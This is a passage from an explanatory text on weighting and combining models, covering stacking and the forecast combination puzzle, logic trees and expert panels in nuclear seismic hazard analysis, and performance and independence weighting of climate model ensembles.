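Winkler and Jose's group object to averaging the models' probabilities. In the example with a true mean of 3.4, no weighted average of the eight distributions reproduces the truth, because mixing distributions with different means makes the result too wide. Averaging their quantiles instead, with weights of 0.6 on the model with mean 3 and 0.4 on the model with mean 4, gives exactly the true distribution. More generally, a weighted average of well-calibrated distributions is typically underconfident unless they are identical. This is less of a problem when the individual models are overconfident, because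 the extra width helps correct for that.

### Weights that vary with the inputs

In the ten-case example, model A predicted better in 60% of cases and had a stacking weight of 0.59. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, prove that when models' predictions differ sharply, weighting each model by the share of cases in which it predicts best is nearly optimal. This suggests that the weights should vary from case to case if an analyst can tell in advance which cases suit which model.

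They illustrate this with an input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the probability of "yes" equals x. One model always predicts 0.5 and the other predicts √x. The √x model has a better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69, but the constant model predicts better when x is between about 0.25 and 0.67.

Choosing separate weights for each group of cases would overfit small groups. Hierarchical stacking puts a prior on the weights that pulls each group toward the overall average, and estimates the strength of that pull from the data. The weights of groups with few observations move most toward the average. The weights can also change smoothly with a continuous input such as distance.

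Yao and colleagues tested this on the well data with five models. They fitted the models to 2,000 households, tested them on the other 1,020, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score, the best calibration, and the best results on the households that each method predicted worst. Choosing the weights without pooling gave the worst calibration. Only 7% of respondents had a high-school education or more, so the unpooled weights for that group depended largely on chance. Nearly all the unpooled weights were close to 0 or 1.

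### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have combined forecasts for decades, with less success using estimated weights. In 1989 Clemen reviewed more than 200 articles and concluded that the simple average should be the benchmark, as *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021) recounts. Stock and Watson later called the difficulty of beating the simple average the "forecast combination puzzle," according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, still finds that equal weights often outperform more complicated schemes.

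The main explanation is error in estimating the weights. Steel reports that Smith and Wallis showed that a simple average can beat weights estimated from data if the best weights are close to equal. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are 0.73 and 0.27, which give the combination an error variance of 96.8. Equal weights give 99.25, so even perfect weights would reduce the variance by only about 2.5%.

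An analyst has to estimate those weights from past errors, which adds roughly 96.8/n to the variance when there are n past forecasts. It therefore takes about 40 scored forecasts to match the simple average. With 20, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.33, so a true weight of 0.73 could easily be estimated as 0.4 or 1. Ten models have nine free weights, which makes the added variance about nine times as large. These figures assume that the models' relative accuracy is stable. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* adds that sudden changes in the process being forecast probably make estimated weights even less reliable.

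*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) emphasizes a different source of noise. The models' parameters are estimated too, and the resulting variability can hide even large differences due to the weights, which makes it hard to distinguish a weighted combination from a simple average with the usual tests. If so, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

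The forecast combination puzzle is a reason to be cautious about the case for stacking. The regression simulations compared seven methods, none of which was a simple average, and Franck noted that nearly equal weights on the 15 models did adequately in one case. Estimated weights should help most when the models differ greatly in quality and there is a long record of their performance.

### Weather forecasts

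Weather forecasters can check their predictions within days, and do so constantly. Commenting on the paper by Yao and colleagues, the statistician Merlise Clyde cites weather forecasting as a field where combining whole distributions has been quite successful. The method that Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues proposed for it in 2005 is called Bayesian model averaging, but it weights each model by how well its recent forecasts matched the weather. The physical models produce their forecasts without using the data that set the weights, so the method doesn't need to leave out observations one at a time.

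The method also corrects each model's bias before combining. If model k forecasts a temperature μₖ, the combined distribution uses aₖ + bₖμₖ, with aₖ and bₖ estimated from past errors. Clyde shows why this can matter more than the weights. Suppose the eight normal models have means of 1 to 8, but the true mean is 42. BMA will put all its weight on the model with mean 8, and stacking can't do better, because no blend of the eight has a mean above 8. Past errors reveal the bias, and a correction can remove it. Yao and colleagues accept that stacking can't do better than the best blend of the candidate models.

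### When there are few outcomes to score

All these methods need many scored outcomes of the kind being forecast, and for rare events a short record can be misleading. Suppose one model gives an accident a yearly probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.1. After ten years without an accident, BMA with equal priors still gives the second model a weight of 0.26. Stacking gives it zero, and would do so after just one year without an accident, because any weight on the second model lowers the score. A prior on the stacking weights would prevent this, but with so little data the estimated weights would depend mostly on that prior.

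Forecasters can score models of rare events on intermediate outcomes, which are more common. The United States elects a president once every four years, but pollsters publish results throughout the campaign. Yao and colleagues used eight models to forecast state and national polls during the 2016 race. Each week they set the weights using the previous four weeks and forecast the next week's polls. Hierarchical stacking predicted best, followed by ordinary stacking, stacking without pooling, and picking a single model. The advantage of hierarchical stacking was largest early in the campaign, when polls were scarce.

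This shows that intermediate outcomes can distinguish between models long before the main event. But the test scored forecasts of polls rather than of the vote, and if the polls shared an error, a model could predict them well and still get the election wrong. In their reply to commenters, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that predicts well in the short term may do badly in the long run. They suggest scoring forecasts at the horizon of interest. This is practical for next week's polls, but scoring a forecast made 20 years ahead means waiting 20 years for the result.

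## Weighting models by expert judgment: logic trees in seismic and nuclear safety

Engineers designing a nuclear reactor need to know how hard the ground might shake, and they can't wait for earthquakes to show which model is right. The shaking that contributes most to a plant's seismic risk typically recurs at a site once in 10,000 to a million years, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). SSHAC is a committee whose procedure for using experts the NRC recommends. A site's own record gives little evidence for choosing between models of such rare events. Two centuries without damaging shaking would favor a yearly rate of 0.00001 over one of 0.001 by a factor of only 1.2.

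Seismologists still have a good deal of evidence, including maps of faults, catalogs of small earthquakes, traces of prehistoric ones in the soil and recordings of large ones elsewhere. Somebody has to judge how far that evidence applies to a particular site. The case for expert weights is that experts should therefore make this judgment openly and give reasons that others can challenge. Early US practice left the judgment implicit. License applicants chose a largest credible earthquake and relied on "conservatism" without estimating any probabilities. Later studies found that the median yearly frequency of exceeding the design shaking differed between plants by a factor of nearly 100.

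### Hazard curves and logic trees

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which Allin Cornell introduced in 1968, combines two models. A source model gives the places, sizes and rates of possible earthquakes. A ground-motion model gives the shaking each would cause at the site, including the scatter between earthquakes of the same size and distance. For a level of shaking a, the yearly rate of exceedance is

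λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ P(shaking > a | earthquake i),

where νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes of type i. For example, an earthquake that occurs once in 1,000 years on average, and has a 1% chance of shaking the site harder than a, contributes 0.00001 to the rate. Repeating the sum for many values of a gives a seismic hazard curve, which falls as the shaking gets stronger.

Each curve assumes one source model and one ground-motion model. A logic tree represents uncertainty about both. *Logic Trees*, part of the documentation for the hazard-modeling program OpenQuake, credits the idea to Kulkarni and colleagues in 1984. The tree has a fork for each open question and a branch for each possible answer. The weights at each fork sum to one, and the weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it.

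Suppose experts assign weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to source models A and B. Under each source model, they assign weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to ground-motion models 1 and 2. The rates below are for one level of shaking, in units of 10⁻⁵ per year.

| Path | Weight | Rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| A, 2 | 0.18 | 5 | 0.90 |
| B, 1 | 0.28 | 4 | 1.12 |
| B, 2 | 0.12 | 100 | 12.00 |

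The mean rate is about 14.4 × 10⁻⁵, or once in 6,900 years. The weighted median is 4 × 10⁻⁵, or once in 25,000 years, so a regulator's choice between the mean and a percentile as the basis for design matters a great deal. The last path has a weight of only 0.12 but accounts for 83% of the mean. Removing it and rescaling the other weights would lower the mean to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

Real logic trees are much larger. *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard* (Powers, Shome and Petersen, 2017) describes the tree used for the official hazard map of California. Its source model has seven main forks, including choices between two maps of the faults, four models of how fast the faults slip and three values for the statewide rate of earthquakes. The seven forks make 1,440 paths. Five ground-motion models, each with three levels of shaking, bring the total to 21,600.

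At four of the seven forks, the working group that built the source model gave every branch the same weight, usually because it saw no good reason to prefer one. Its weights for the slip models show the role of judgment. Two models that rely heavily on satellite positioning data started with weights of 0.2 each. One produced some alarmingly high slip rates, so the group cut its weight to 0.1 and raised the other's to 0.3, without any new evidence in the other's favor. This kept the total weight at 0.6 for the models based mainly on geology and 0.4 for those based mainly on satellite data.

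### Two studies of the same reactors

In the 1980s two organizations estimated the earthquake hazard at reactor sites in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sent written questionnaires to one panel on earthquake sources and another on ground motion. The experts answered separately and anonymously, without workshops. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities, formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. The teams shared a database and discussed rival hypotheses in workshops. Project staff handled ground motion.

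The two studies had 56 sites in common, and their results differed significantly. At the frequencies that matter most for reactor risk, Livermore's mean hazard was systematically higher. The NRC describes two causes in the Livermore study.

One was the treatment of earthquake rates. Seismologists usually write the yearly number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude M as log₁₀ N = a − bM. Data on small earthquakes tie the two parameters together, because a lower b requires a lower a to match the same count. Livermore's inputs lacked this correlation. If a is 3 and b is 1, there is on average one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 6 or more every 1,000 years. Lowering b to 0.8 while keeping the count at magnitude 4 fixed makes earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more 2.5 times as frequent. Lowering b without adjusting a makes them 16 times as frequent and contradicts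 the record of small earthquakes.

The other cause was a single ground-motion expert, whose estimates were well outside the range given by the other four panel members. An outlier can dominate an average of rates. If four experts give a rate of 0.00001 and a fifth gives 0.001, the mean with equal weights is about 0.0002, twenty times the rate the other four gave. Livermore later revised its results with a composite ground-motion model, which largely removed the outlier's effect, but the two studies still disagreed.

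### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the U.S. Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to resolve the disagreement. The committee decided to recommend a better method instead of ruling on which study was right. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that results differ because of procedure, not technical differences. But the committee had not searched the two studies for specific errors, so the published support for that conclusion is thin. The missing correlation could count as either kind of difference, since it was a technical mistake that a different way of questioning the experts might have prevented.

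The process separates roles that earlier studies had mixed up. Resource experts supply data. Proponents argue for particular models, usually their own. Evaluators hear and question the proponents, then build a tree that represents all the models worth taking seriously. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) drew on experience with several large studies in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*. They observe that quite a few earth scientists became known by insisting that they were right and their rivals wrong, and that such people make good proponents but often fail as evaluators.

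The committee defined four levels of study, so that the effort could match the stakes.

| Level | Who builds the model | How they consult other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One analyst or a small team | Reading published work |
| 2 | A team | Contacting proponents and people who hold data |
| 3 | A team | Questioning them together in workshops |
| 4 | Several evaluators or teams, whose models a facilitator combines | The same workshops, where evaluators also challenge each other |

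*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a summary of the method, distinguishes four kinds of consensus. Experts might all believe the same model, all hold the same probability distribution, agree that a composite distribution represents their panel, or agree that it represents the scientific community as a whole. The committee sought only the last kind, which it thought was the easiest to reach, so the evaluators don't have to agree with each other about earthquakes.

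This aim also gave the committee a way to handle outliers. One expert in an earlier study was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that view 20%. But if the panel agrees that only one in a hundred specialists would support it, the facilitator can give it 1%. In the example with rates of 0.00001 and 0.001, that change cuts the mean by a factor of about ten. The committee counted a view as an outlier only if it was far from the others and its holder couldn't support it with solid data or reasoning, so a well-argued minority view should keep its weight.

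Otherwise the committee wanted equal weights for the evaluators, though not for the models they consider. It held that equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and are either independent or about equally dependent on each other. Experts with similar training and data are unlikely to be independent, so the process tries to make them equally dependent by giving everyone the same data and having them hear the same arguments. This is the opposite of Livermore's approach. The drawback is that when the evaluators end up with similar distributions, their agreement adds little support, because they reached it together.

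### Reviews and revisions

The National Academies reviewed the committee's work in the 1990s. Their *Summary and Conclusions* praises the facilitated discussions and the separation of roles, but the reviewers were "not sure that experts can truly assess the view of the whole informed community." They thought the recommended statistics were sometimes more sophisticated than the data warranted, and that combining opinions by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula. They had also asked the committee to document the lessons it drew from earlier studies, but did not get the details they wanted.

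The NRC has revised the guidance twice. The 2012 version added detail on running studies at levels 3 and 4 and advised against calling the process "expert elicitation." That term usually refers to extracting probabilities experts already hold, whereas SSHAC evaluators are supposed to learn and change their minds. Hanks and colleagues expected most evaluators to widen their distributions as they heard other views.

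The current version, the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), lists five features required of every study: defined roles, an objective evaluation of the available data and models, their integration into a distribution, full documentation and independent peer review. The aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations," where the center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it and the range is its upper and lower limits. The 1997 guidelines had referred to the interpretations of the informed technical community. The new wording partly addresses the National Academies' doubt, since evaluators no longer have to guess what a whole profession would think, though they do have to decide which interpretations are defensible.

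That decision can matter more than any of the weights. The NRC tells evaluators not to give a low weight to a model they consider indefensible just to include every view. One reason is that such a branch can have unforeseen effects on the result. In the four-path example, adding a branch with a weight of 0.01 and a rate of 0.01 would raise the mean by about 70%. But the NRC also warns that distributions tend to be too narrow, because people underestimate their uncertainty and published models may not cover all the possibilities. Wrongly rejecting a model gives it a weight of zero, and no later step in the calculation can correct the mistake.

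A peer review panel follows each study from the start and must confirm at the end that the evaluators considered the relevant models, gave adequate reasons and captured the range. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove they succeeded, and says a study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. This is a fair defense of using judgment, but without a test, the panel's approval is evidence of careful work and not of accurate rates. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) raise a related objection to the whole field in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, writing that objective testing has never validated PSHA.

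The guidance also includes steps to limit bias. An expert who sees an early hazard estimate may become anchored to it, so the NRC suggests dividing early results by a reference value to hide the actual level of shaking. It also recommends that evaluators not document their preliminary models in detail, because people become reluctant to change what they have written up. But without detailed records, outsiders can't easily tell how far group discussion moved each expert, or in which direction.

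### Experience in Switzerland and Nevada

PEGASOS, the first level 4 study outside the United States, covered four Swiss nuclear plants and ended in 2004. Its mean hazard was higher than in studies from some 15 years earlier. The plants' owners, who had paid for it, concluded that the SSHAC process leads to an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties," as Klügel wrote in 2005. The worry is reasonable, because if every expert adds unlikely but severe possibilities, the mean rises even when nobody's best estimate changes.

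The organization that managed the study traced most of the increase to the earlier work, which had mishandled the scatter in ground motion and contained a calculation error. Other seismologists published a rebuttal of Klügel, and the NRC regards the matter as settled. The explanation does account for most of the increase, but it doesn't show that the new distribution has the right width. The project also had experts judge properties of the soil beneath the plants, although engineers could have measured them. The NRC concluded that judgment should not replace data that are reasonably easy to get. The owners began a follow-up with new site measurements, still using the SSHAC process.

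The only direct repeat of an expert study that the NRC describes was for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste repository. In 1996 a panel of ten experts estimated the chance that a volcano would disrupt the repository. A new study in 2008 started from scratch, with extensive new data and better methods, and its distribution was very similar. The similarity is encouraging evidence that such estimates are stable, though it doesn't test their accuracy. It is weaker evidence that a different group would have reached the same answer, because six of the eight experts in the new study had served on the original panel.

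Cost has pushed practice toward level 3. Hanks and colleagues report that level 4 studies took three to four years. At level 3, a single team owns the result, and sponsors can run a regional study whose results many sites share. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC told the operators of all US power reactors to reassess their hazards, and they used level 3 studies to do it. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly sponsored a new source model for the central and eastern states, partly to avoid another split like the one in the 1980s. A shared model prevents such a split, but it also removes the kind of comparison that revealed Livermore's problems.

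Analysts have more recently applied the SSHAC process to the effect of soil and rock near the surface. Earlier studies had often handled this effect outside the process, without considering alternatives as systematically. Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2021), in *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2*, tested the approach at two sites and found that uncertainty about the local ground was at least as large as uncertainty about the earthquake sources and ground-motion models.

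Logic trees are also standard outside nuclear safety. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2023) describes the maps used in US building codes. More than 50 reviewers and hundreds of scientists and users advised the developers. For most of the country, the model gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three methods of removing aftershocks from the earthquake record. Its developers say it is best suited to shaking that recurs every 475 to 10,000 years, and that rarer shaking requires detailed studies of individual faults, like the studies done for nuclear sites.

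### Reactor accidents and scored experts

Nuclear engineers also use expert judgment about what happens inside a reactor. WASH-1400 (1975), the first probabilistic study of US reactor safety, had about 60 staff and consultants but no formal method for eliciting their judgments. Its successor, NUREG-1150 (1987–1991), used seven panels of experts to study possible severe accidents at five US plants. Some questions concerned processes that nobody had observed at full scale, such as how much the pressure in the containment building would rise when a molten core broke through the reactor vessel. The experts drew on competing computer models and experiments, and gave their answers as probability distributions. The analysts generally averaged these with equal weights, then sampled from the result to see how the uncertainty affected the estimated risk. Each expert's distribution therefore reflected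 the weight that expert gave to rival physical models, which did not appear as separate branches of a logic tree.

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance. Each expert answers test questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value.

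Let pⱼ be those expected shares and sⱼ the shares actually observed in N questions. The calibration score is

C = P( χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σⱼ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ) ),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. This is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose there are 20 questions.

| Answers in the four ranges | Calibration score |
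|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

The expert in the bottom row gave 90% intervals that missed half the answers. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration dominates the product, so even if the overconfident expert's information score were three times that of the perfectly calibrated one, the calibrated expert would get about 2,400 times as much weight.

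Tests that hold back some of the questions have mostly favored performance weights over equal weights, although critics such as Robert Clemen have questioned how large and reliable the advantage is. The harder problem for rare events is choosing the test questions. Seismologists can predict the shaking in recorded earthquakes, but that skill may not carry over to predicting shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years.

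Budnitz and colleagues cite Cooke among the sources of mathematical models that a facilitator could use to check a judgment, but they didn't make scoring experts on test questions part of the process. This matters most for a lone dissenter. SSHAC's 1997 guidelines would give an unsupported minority view a weight close to its share of the profession, whereas Cooke's method would give the dissenter most of the weight if they had the best record on the test questions. If those questions are relevant, Cooke's method protects better against an error the whole profession shares.

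### What a branch weight means

The mean of a logic tree is the same mixture formula, so it raises the same question of what the weights are. Two SSHAC studies used different kinds of weights. At Yucca Mountain, experts estimated the shaking for specific cases, such as an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 on a particular kind of fault 4 km away. Hanks and colleagues say that the weights in that tree can count as probabilities because they describe a distribution for a quantity. But the experts had to make an enormous number of these estimates. In PEGASOS, the experts weighted whole ground-motion models by their relative scientific merit. This was easier to do and easier for others to follow, but it was more subjective, and the weights were grades rather than probabilities.

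The difference affects how to read the results. In the four-path example, paths with a combined weight of 0.88 give rates of 0.00005 or less. If the weights are probabilities, there is an 88% chance that the true rate is in that range. If they are grades of merit, they don't support that conclusion, and a percentile of the tree describes only the spread of the weighted models. OpenQuake dates an intense debate over these interpretations to 2005.

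Treating the weights as probabilities requires the branches at each fork to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that exactly one is right. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), doubt that real trees meet this requirement and trace many of the method's pitfalls to it. In the California tree, for example, five research groups developed the ground-motion models independently but from the same database of recordings, so the models overlap, and nobody thinks that one of them must be exactly true. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes mutually exclusive branches and that this assumption may be wrong.

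Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the axioms of probability are an obstacle only if a branch's weight is the probability that its model is true. The weight could instead be the probability that the model is the best one on the list. Exactly one model can be the best, apart from ties, so the weights can obey the axioms even in the M-open case. But they still don't support the usual reading of the result, because a model with a 70% chance of being the best of five doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of giving the correct hazard rate, and all five rates could be too low.

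Even experts who agree on what the weights mean may struggle to assign them consistently. Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, address this problem and note that choosing and evaluating models is especially hard in regions with few earthquakes. Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, argue that logic trees have conceptual and practical drawbacks, and consider ensemble modeling as an alternative. An ensemble treats the models' results as a sample from a wider distribution, so it doesn't require one of them to be right.

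Logic trees can also be so large that an outsider would find it very hard to recalculate the hazard. Hanks and colleagues report trees with about 10²⁰ combinations of branches. Many of the branches hardly affect the result. Simplified versions of the Yucca Mountain and PEGASOS models reproduced the main features of the uncertainty about 100 times faster, but other analysts built them years later, so the evaluators responsible for the originals had not approved them.

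### Backbone models

The abstract of *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* states that a logic tree's branches and weights must together represent an underlying continuous distribution. A handful of published ground-motion models may do this badly, because research groups chose which models to develop and the spread among them need not match seismologists' uncertainty. Douglas, in *Capturing geographically varying uncertainty earthquake ground motion models*, argues that uncertainty should be larger in places with few recordings than in well-monitored regions such as coastal California, but that hazard models often don't reflect this.

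The California tree partly remedies this by including three versions of each ground-motion model. The central version is weighted 0.63, and one higher and one lower version are weighted 0.185 each, which approximates a normal distribution. Its developers assumed an uncertainty of 50% for large earthquakes at close range, where recordings are scarce, and scaled it for other cases by the number of earthquakes available. At a site in Los Angeles, this added spread affected the calculated hazard more than any other fork in the tree, including the choice among the five published models.

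In a backbone approach, the analyst starts from one well-understood ground-motion model and creates the branches by adjusting it. According to *Construction of a Ground-Motion Logic Tree through Host-to-Target Region Adjustments* (2022), analysts doing site-specific studies are rapidly abandoning the older practice of choosing published models and weighting them by vaguely defined applicability. The paper adjusts a model that Chiou and Youngs published in 2014, first for how earthquakes in the target region release energy, then for how the rock there weakens the waves, and separately for the ground beneath the site. Each adjustment has its own fork, with branches for the plausible values.

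Suppose the backbone predicts shaking of 0.20 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Branches that multiply it by 0.7, 1 and 1.4 give 0.14, 0.20 and 0.28 g. The weights now describe uncertainty about a quantity, so they are much easier to interpret as probabilities than weights that rank whole models. Analysts can also widen the spread where data are scarce, without waiting for someone to publish a more extreme model.

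The method turns much of the structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. This helps if the backbone's equations are roughly right and only its numbers need to change between regions. But in all three branches of the example, shaking grows with magnitude and fades with distance in the same way. If the real pattern has a different shape, no weighting of those branches will reproduce it, and the analyst needs adjustments that vary with magnitude and distance, or another backbone.

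## Running many models side by side: climate ensembles

A backbone logic tree varies the numbers inside one set of equations, whereas climate scientists can compare different sets of equations because dozens of research centers have each built a model of the whole climate system. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has coordinated their work for four decades, as Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) explain in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. The centers run a common set of experiments with the same inputs, such as a scenario for future emissions, and publish the results. Differences between the results then come from the models and natural variability.

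CMIP works in phases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies heavily on each one. The seventh phase, CMIP7, is now under way, and more than 30 centers expect to contribute. Some centers submit several models, and many run the same model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. One collection of 129 runs from the sixth phase, CMIP6, came from 33 models, and one Canadian model supplied 50 of them.

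Climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity" because it includes as many models as are available. Nobody chose them to be independent or to cover the range of reasonable views. The alternative is to run one model many times with different values for its uncertain numbers, such as how quickly cloud droplets turn into rain. That lets the analyst cover a chosen range systematically, but it mostly measures parameter uncertainty, since every version has the same equations. CMIP does include models with different structures, though it samples those structures haphazardly.

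### The case for equal weights

IPCC reports before the sixth mostly gave each model the same weight, a practice known as "model democracy." Modeling centers make different but plausible choices about which processes to include and how to represent them. To weight one model above another, an analyst needs to know how well each projects a warmer climate, but can score them only against past outcomes.

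Even supporters of weighting acknowledge this problem. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, note that the error in a model's rainfall is easy to measure, but scientists don't agree on how to convert it into skill at projection. Some errors don't help in judging a model's projections. For example, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* that a model's error in today's average global temperature isn't correlated with how much warming it projects. Modelers also use past observations to develop and tune their models, so a good fit to the past may partly reflect the tuning.

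Poorly chosen weights can make an average less accurate than equal weights would. Suppose ten models have independent errors of the same typical size. Averaging them equally cuts the typical error to 32% of one model's. Giving half the weight to one model and dividing the rest equally cuts it only to 53%. If the test used to choose that model is unrelated to future warming, the weighting loses much of the benefit of averaging. This risk is smaller when there are many models and the weights differ only mildly. Some people also object on political grounds, because they think it inappropriate for an international assessment to eliminate a country's model.

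Knutti and colleagues reply that equal weighting also makes strong assumptions. It treats the models as reasonably independent and equally plausible, although many share ideas or code and some reproduce the observed climate much worse than others. It also assumes that the models are scattered around reality and that their range represents the actual uncertainty. But the models have common limitations, which could bias the whole set in one direction. The range would also be too wide if someone submitted a model of Venus, or too narrow if every model lacked the same process.

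### Two readings of the spread

The error that remains after averaging depends on how the models relate to the truth. One interpretation, "truth plus error," writes model i's projection as xᵢ = T + eᵢ, where T is the actual outcome and the errors eᵢ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The errors cancel as models are added, so the standard error of the average of N models is s/√N.

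Under the other reading, the truth is one more draw from the distribution that produced the models. Adding models then gives a more precise estimate of the center of that distribution, but the truth may still lie anywhere within it. If the distribution has standard deviation s and there are N models, the standard deviation of the truth around the models' average is s√(1 + 1/N), which never falls below s.

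Suppose the models' projections of warming have a standard deviation of 0.8°C.

| Number of models | Uncertainty if models scatter around the truth | Uncertainty if the truth is one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36°C | 0.88°C |
| 20 | 0.18°C | 0.82°C |
| 80 | 0.09°C | 0.80°C |

With 80 models, the two readings differ by a factor of nine, although the data and the best estimate are the same. Knutti and colleagues consider the truth-plus-error reading "problematic" because it gives overly narrow ranges when there are many models. Under that reading, scientists could become almost certain about future warming just by building more models of the same kind.

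The other reading is safer, but it still assumes that the real climate behaves like a member of the ensemble. If no model includes some important feedback, the real climate may come from a different distribution than the models, and the ensemble's spread doesn't show how different. Some critics therefore reject probabilities from ensembles altogether.

### Weighting by skill and independence

Knutti's group avoids asking which model is best overall. They ask which models are adequate for projecting a particular quantity, so a model can get a high weight for Arctic ice and a low one for rainfall in Europe. The analyst first chooses diagnostics, which are features of the observed climate that matter for that quantity. Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations on those diagnostics, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The weight is proportional to

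exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)).

The numerator measures performance, and is 1 for a model that matches the observations exactly and falls toward zero as the distance grows. The denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others. A model unlike any other has a denominator of about 1, so its weight is unaffected. Two identical models that resemble no others each have a denominator of 2, so together they count as one. This deals with the near-duplicates that distort Bayesian model averaging, although similarity is measured from the models' output rather than their code.

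The two widths, σ_D and σ_S, control how strongly each part acts. If σ_D is 0.37, a model at distance 0.5 from the observations gets about 240 times as much weight as one at distance 1, before any adjustment for similarity. If σ_D is 0.57, it gets 10 times as much, and as σ_D grows further the weights approach equality. The width σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. With σ_S at 0.5, a model whose only near neighbor is at distance 0.5 loses about a quarter of its weight. The similarity term stops distinguishing between models when σ_S is so small that they all count as independent, or so large that they all count as copies.

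To choose σ_D, Knutti's group used a "perfect model" test. They treated one model as the truth, weighted the others by how well they matched its simulated past, and checked whether its simulated future fell within the weighted 5–95% range. They repeated this with each model in turn. The range should contain the "truth" about 90% of the time, and 0.37 was the smallest σ_D that achieved this. Smaller values gave best estimates that correlated better with the outcomes, but made the ranges too narrow. Near-copies in the ensemble may have made the test too easy. When the group kept only one model per institution, the test gave a σ_D of 0.57, which made the projected ranges about 20% wider.

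The test assumes that the real climate is like one more model. It can expose weights that are too aggressive, but not an error that all the models share. A stronger test would set the weights with data up to 1990, say, and score projections for 2020. Knutti and colleagues say this is rarely possible, because the early records are too short or poor, the signal takes decades to emerge from natural variability, and modelers have already seen what happened after 1990.

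The similarity term also has a weakness, because it may reduce the weights of independent models that come to resemble each other as they approach reality. Knutti and colleagues think this matters little so far, because models are typically much further from the observations than near-copies are from each other.

### Arctic sea ice

Their main example is the extent of Arctic sea ice in September under a moderate emissions scenario. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Simple corrections for these errors mostly fail, because a model that has already lost its ice can't lose any more. The group weighted the models on average ice extent, its trend since 1980, and the pattern and variability of surface temperature.

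The unweighted projections for 2100 were too spread out to support a conclusion. The weighted projections suggested a nearly ice-free September, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometers of ice. Each of the four diagnostics, used alone, gave either much the same result as equal weights or a faster decline. But the observed ice had shrunk faster than even the weighted average, which suggested that natural variability had contributed to the loss. The group therefore warned that weighting models on the recent trend alone could be unreliable.

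In *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, Collins calls the method a step forward but "not the final word," and suggests that the group chose an easy case, because models' errors in present-day ice are strongly related to their projections of future ice. For rainfall, models disagree in some places even on whether it will increase or decrease, they all share some errors, and nobody has found a simple observation that separates good projections from bad ones. Knutti and colleagues accept that equal weights may be the safest choice when nobody knows which diagnostics matter, and they ask anyone who uses weights to show the unweighted results as well.

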